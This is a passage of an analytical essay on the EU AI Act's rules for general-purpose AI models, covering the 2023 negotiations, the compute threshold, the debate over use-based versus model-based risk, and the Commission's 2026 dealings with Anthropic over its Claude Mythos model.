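The Commission offered its own compromise text on 19 November. It kept the tiers, with computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk, and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Borrowing from the three governments, it let developers meet their documentation duty with "model cards", which resembled the proposed data sheets, and provided for voluntary codes of practice to explain how to comply. Taylor Wessing notes that the text did not mention sanctions. Negotiators discussed it on 21 November and accepted it as the new basis for their talks, but they were still deadlocked after another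 meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

A day later the Spanish presidency sent the governments a fuller version. Its covering note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), said the text contained "only very limited obligations". It also argued that the Council and Parliament shared the same concerns and had merely started from different points in the chain, the Council from systems with high-risk uses and Parliament from the models inside them. The text therefore had rules for both. For example, a developer whose general-purpose system could be used directly for a high-risk purpose would have to state that use in its instructions and make the system comply.

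The last trilogue began on 6 December. In its first part, the negotiators reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose AI models, and Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarised the terms the next day. They reached a deal on the whole Act late on 8 December, after 37 hours of talks according to Breton's *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025.

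### Two sets of duties

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many systems. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The CV-ranking firm can therefore require its supplier to explain what the model can and cannot do. The firm does not get the training data, and it remains responsible for the finished tool.

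Providers of free and open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. During the negotiations, the Spanish presidency proposed abolishing all exemptions for open-source models, according to Mangin.

A model with systemic risk has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so its failure or misuse could cause large-scale damage. Its provider must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. Systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities and how widely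 it may spread, rather than on its intended use.

The three governments got codes of practice into the final Act, and a provider can show compliance by following an approved code. They did not get their way on penalties, as the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The 10^25 threshold

Capability is hard to measure before a model is in use, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The November text had set this threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and had a separate threshold of 10,000 business users. In the final deal, the number of users became one of several criteria the Commission can use to designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic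 risk.

Engineers can estimate the number of operations from two figures: a model's parameters, which are the numerical values that training adjusts, and its training tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. This gives:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

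Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, but the 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens. At the November figure of 10^26, neither model would have met the compute test.

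A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the Act's explanation that developers plan and reserve computing power well ahead, so they should know the total before training ends. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines with an annex on estimating compute, either from the hardware used or from the model's architecture. After the deal, Techzine complained in *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* that it was unclear whom the stricter rules would cover. The compute threshold removes some of that uncertainty, although the Commission still depends on developers to report their own figures.

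The European AI Forum had objected to any such measure in October 2023, arguing that the number of operations does not correlate with a model's capabilities and that the threshold would need constant updating. The first claim goes too far, because developers pay for more computation largely to get more capable models. But better methods and data can produce a capable model with less computation, and an old threshold can catch models no longer among the most advanced. The warning about updates has held up well. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and experts and governments had urged it to do so, but it had not committed to an update.

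### The Commission's role and Sioli's silence

Commission officials suggested the tiers in October and wrote the compromise wording in November, so the Commission was shaping the rules as well as mediating. The International Bar Association places it on Parliament's side, since France and Germany wanted much lighter rules than either institution did. But the text of 19 November softened the duties Parliament had asked for. Both the association's view and the text are consistent with a Commission that wanted binding rules for models and was willing to lighten them to get them through the Council.

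The Commission also had a stake in the outcome, because it was helping to write rules that would enlarge its own powers. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Commission (2025) describes itself in a consultation paper as "exclusively responsible" for supervising the providers of general-purpose models. The Spanish presidency justified this by the need for central oversight, and said that placing the new AI Office inside the Commission would make the best use of resources. Kroet reported that the Commission formed the office by restructuring an existing AI unit. Officials who had worked on the law therefore went on to enforce it, which gave the office experienced staff from the start.

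Sioli's department explained its position in public during the trilogues. On 7 November, three days before the walk-out, Yordanka Ivanova of DG CNECT spoke at a Parliament workshop (García Higuera, 2023, *Generative AI*). She said that a system such as ChatGPT could have both low-risk and high-risk uses. The Council would therefore make providers share information with users, while Parliament focused on how developers designed the models. She took neither side and thought the institutions could reconcile their approaches by the end of the year.

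No comparable statement by Sioli has come to light, nor has any quotation of hers from the trilogue months. The OECD listed her as a speaker at a 2023 conference, but the listing gives only her post and career. Press coverage of the dispute quotes Breton, members of Parliament and unnamed officials. Subscription services such as MLex and POLITICO Pro followed the talks closely and may have quoted her. Her silence would not be unusual for an official whose institution was brokering a deal, since publicly favouring one draft could have made the other side less willing to accept the Commission's help.

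Given her position, Sioli probably oversaw work on the compromise, but that does not show whether she suggested the tiers, welcomed them or accepted them only to reach a deal. Her known remarks on generative AI date from after the agreement and include her talk at Università Cattolica and, probably, a 2024 keynote on AI governance listed in the programme of CERRE (2024).

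## Whether rules for models fit a law built on uses

The 2021 proposal held that duties should grow with risk and that a system's intended purpose determines its risk. Under the final Act, a company that trains a large enough model must assess its systemic risks before anyone has decided whether to use it to write birthday greetings or rank job applicants. Such a rule can still make duties grow with risk, but it does not depend on the model's purpose. Much of the dispute is about whether this is still the approach Sioli had defended.

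### The case that the model rules break the principle

On 27 November 2023, with the trilogue deadlocked, DOT Europe and five other technology associations published a joint statement against the draft rules for models. They called the rules "not consistent with the AI Act's technology neutral risk-based approach". In their view, the Act regulated what people do with AI, whatever the technique. On that view, a law about uses has no reason to single out large language models, because a rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether the ranking software runs on one or on a simple formula. The associations also objected that labels such as "highly capable" had no clear link to the risk of the final product.

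Google (2023) had argued in October that rules for general-purpose AI should cover only systems used in high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, similarly defended the three-country paper by saying that Europe should "regulate the applications and not the technology" (quoted in ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*). In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, rejected the related argument that no other product is regulated at the level of the model. It pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes a model a product in its own right.

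The associations themselves wanted the Act to ensure that model developers tell the companies building on their models what the models can and cannot do, so they accepted that rules on uses work poorly if developers can withhold this information. Their objection is stronger against the duties for systemic risk and the copyright duties. They thought the copyright duties "out of place" in a law on health, safety and fundamental rights, and said no impact assessment supported them.

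Mazzini agreed that the model rules did not fit. In April 2024, while still at the Commission, he said that rules for general-purpose AI lay outside the risk-based scheme, according to the machine transcript published by Digital Watch. He had seen people try to fit them in, but thought they needed a different measure. He was more critical after he left. In slides for a digitalswitzerland talk in August 2025, he listed the shift from applications to models among the changes that made the law more complex. He wrote that "use is what matters (good or bad)" and called the model rules "vague".

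A month later he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that alarm and time pressure lead to bad laws, and that he had "doubts about whether AI technology should be regulated at all", as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. He blamed the rush on the arrival of ChatGPT.

Mazzini led the drafting, so his account is strong evidence of what the risk-based approach meant in 2021. It is a less complete history of the model rules, because France and the Czech presidency had proposed duties for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. The tiers and the compute threshold did come later, under the pressure he describes.

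His complaints also go well beyond models. In his interviews with Spence he criticised the lack of exemptions for small companies and said he would now regulate sector by sector, although he still believed in "the value of regulating AI". In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon understood him to be blaming mainly the model rules in the Swiss interview, and replied that the Act's basic legal concepts also cause large problems. Ebers, who supports risk-based regulation, makes the narrower criticism that the model category is "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach".

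### What intended purpose missed

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argued that the principle was at fault. They wrote in February 2023, after the Council had settled its position but before Parliament had. They observed that, unlike the systems the proposal was written for, generative AI is not built for a particular context, and that anyone who can write a sentence can use it, so it spreads on an unprecedented scale.

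They showed that a law based on intended purpose could treat such a model in only two ways, both bad. If the high-risk duties began only when someone used the model in a high-risk field, they would begin too late, because any bias or unlawfully obtained data would already have passed into many products. The Council's draft also let a developer avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, which left it with almost no incentive to deal with such problems early. If instead every model counted as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, the law would burden many harmless uses.

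Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore proposed a "general-risk category" with its own duties, much as the 2021 proposal treated chatbots and deepfakes separately. The data rules would have to cover what they called extraction fairness, meaning whether developers may take people's work for training without their knowledge or any payment. The proposal's data requirements dealt mainly with whether data were accurate, complete and free of bias.

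They also doubted that a fixed list could name the risks, since nobody could predict how people would use these models. They suggested borrowing from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to check regularly for harm to rights and society. They warned that developers were writing their own risk classes into their contracts, and wanted regulators to examine whether such terms were fair. OpenAI's terms, for example, listed health care, finance and news among "greater risk" uses, though not all of these were high-risk under the Act.

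Lawmakers later gave such models separate rules, much as the essay had advised, though not necessarily because of it. The duty to publish a summary of training data only partly addresses the concern about extraction, because it may help an author discover that a developer used her books but does not entitle her to payment.

A firm that sells CV-ranking software can test its finished tool and switch suppliers if the tests show bias, which is a point in favour of the 2021 design. But the firm cannot retrain the model, and testing the rankings will not reveal whether the developer had permission to use the training data. Only the developer can prevent flaws in the model or unauthorised use of data, and it has to do so before the firm becomes a customer.

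### Capability and reach as measures of risk

Kutterer defends a position between these two, arguing that the model rules widen the risk-based approach without abandoning it. Systemic risks by their nature do not belong to a single application, so a law meant to cover them needs a category that does not depend on one. The rules burden a few companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models. The rules' structure also resembles that of the Digital Services Act, which sets basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the largest.

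This argument applies differently to the two sets of duties. The basic duties apply however small a model's risk, so they are hardly graded by risk. They are justified because they make the rules on uses workable, so they fit the law's original design well. The preamble to the 2021 proposal had already said that suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the makers of AI systems, and the final Act turned that expectation into a duty.

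The additional duties do grow with an estimate of risk, based on a model's capabilities and reach, but the estimate is crude, and Kutterer criticises it at length. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Neither definition specifies which capability makes which harm more likely.

Kutterer tests the link between risk and the most advanced models against the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 in 2023. These included false statements, bias, disinformation and help with weapons, and most had already appeared in smaller models. If the law counts only risks specific to the most advanced models, a cheap model used to spread large numbers of false reports during an election might escape the additional duties. A narrow model with dangerous capabilities might also escape them, because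 it lacks the generality that the definition requires.

Kutterer's case therefore holds for the idea that duties should follow risk, provided that capability is a reasonable guide to risk. It does not hold for Sioli's public claim that risk depends on the context of use.

### Sioli on models after the 2023 agreement

At Università Cattolica, Sioli treated generative AI mainly as a problem of dependence. She gave the example of ChatGPT, which was created in the United States and trained on data that often came from there. If Europeans could not build similar models, she said, they would rely on those of others, with risks "both from a data point of view and from a cultural point of view", as Berlucchi quotes her. These risks come from who built a model and what it learned, so they would be present even when the use is harmless. As a remedy, she described public supercomputers on which European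 companies and scientists could train their own models. She did not connect this concern with her statement in the same talk that the level of risk depends on context.

Both lines of thought also appear in her August 2025 interview with CSIS. She explained the duties for providers of general-purpose models and for the most advanced of those models. Later she said that the Commission had in mind "regulating the use of a technology" when it made its proposal, which is accurate for 2021. But she added that the rules "are really only about those applications" that could have a particularly strong impact on society, a description that leaves out the model duties she had explained earlier.

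In the same conversation she said that responsible AI means respecting personal data and copyright when developers train a model, as well as making it safe from "biological or nuclear impacts". This defends duties on developers. She could have argued that such duties prevent harm in many later uses at once, but did not. The interviewer did not ask how the two parts of the law fit together, so the conversation left the tension in her public case unresolved.

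### The code of practice and the Mythos hearings

In explaining how the model rules work, she focused on the voluntary code of practice. The Commission appointed 17 experts to write it, then endorsed it together with the member states. It appeared in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply. Providers of models already on the market have until summer 2027 to comply.

Sioli told CSIS that more than 25 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. France had resisted binding model rules partly to protect Mistral, but the company's signature is weak evidence that it likes the rules. A provider that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, and must show compliance in another way and answer more questions from the AI Office. Sioli compared the code to a checklist that makes the office's work simpler.

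A harder case came in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic at first withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it feared people would use it to exploit software flaws. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities and was the first to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, according to an article by Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Rules based on intended purpose do little against this danger, because no provider would declare a criminal purpose and criminals do not follow the instructions for use.

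The code gave the Commission a basis for discussions with Anthropic. A spokesperson said the code obliged Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities but did not let the AI Office test it.

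Sioli discussed the model before Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May 2026. She said that its "leaping capabilities in cyber" were linked to increases in its other capabilities, and that other models would soon follow (quoted in LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Her concern here was what a model can do before any customer has chosen a use for it. Of her known public remarks, these depart furthest from the argument of 2021. She confirmed that talks had not led to access, and said she hoped Anthropic would honour its commitments under the code if it released the model.

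She also told the committee that from 2 August 2026 the Commission would be able to demand information and access to models, impose fines and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Until then, the Commission depended on goodwill. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through its own programme for selected organisations, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 1 July the Commission said that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized", following an American export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

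Using legal powers over models also requires people who can test them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. But Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, called it "an unknown quantity" compared with its British counterpart, in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The British institute had published its tests of Mythos within six days, though Farrell notes that the institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

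Anthropic attended a second hearing on 14 July. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the company's representative said organisations in its programme had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. This supports Mazzini's point that use matters, since the same capability helps both attackers and defenders. But someone has to decide who gets access before either can act, and at first only the developer can. Sioli told the hearing that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI offered a "blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users. That approach combines her two concerns in practice, because a model's capability is the reason for restricting access and the identity of its users determines who is allowed it. She spoke of "technological sovereignty and security" and did not present the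 approach as a theory of the Act. The American ban had just shown that her earlier worry about dependence was justified.

### How well the law has aged

Sioli and Viola wrote in 2021 that the regulation "would not easily become old", because it set general principles and left details for later. Its broad definition of AI partly supports their claim. The definition covered software that generates content, so lawmakers did not need a new one for the Act to cover a product like ChatGPT. Lawmakers still argued over the wording, and according to Mazzini's slides, the Council wanted it narrower and Parliament wanted it broader.

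The list of high-risk uses has also held up. Mazzini told the Digital Watch audience that the Commission's power to change the list was meant to keep the law up to date. If a new kind of hiring software appears, officials can add it without reopening the Act. This power cannot solve the problem Helberger and Diakopoulos identified, because a model without a particular use cannot be put on a list of uses.

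Intended purpose soon proved inadequate as the only trigger for the law's main duties, so negotiators had to add capability as a second one before the law began to apply.

For models, lawmakers again wrote short general duties and left the detail for later. In his slides, Mazzini counts more than 50 pages for the code, 35 for the Commission's guidelines and 13 for the template on training data, and he sees this as a sign that the law itself is too vague. Yet experts can revise a code without a new law. Kutterer expected codes to keep pace with the technology better than formal standards, which take longer because they require consensus. Events since then favour Kutterer's view, because the code was ready when the model duties began, while late standards helped delay the high-risk rules. However, providers had only weeks to study the code's final text.

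The compute threshold is less flexible because its number is written into the Act. Kutterer predicted that the threshold would "decay over time". *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns that lawmakers who try to keep up with each technical advance will have to revise the law too often. Gstrein and colleagues credit the model rules with a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but leave open whether those rules will last.

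At the May 2026 hearing, Leila Chaibi, a French MEP from The Left group, doubted that EU rules could deal with open-source models of similar power, which she said developers in China or elsewhere might produce within six to twelve months. The Commission replied that its cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof". But once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and an order to withdraw the model from the European market does not remove the copies already made.
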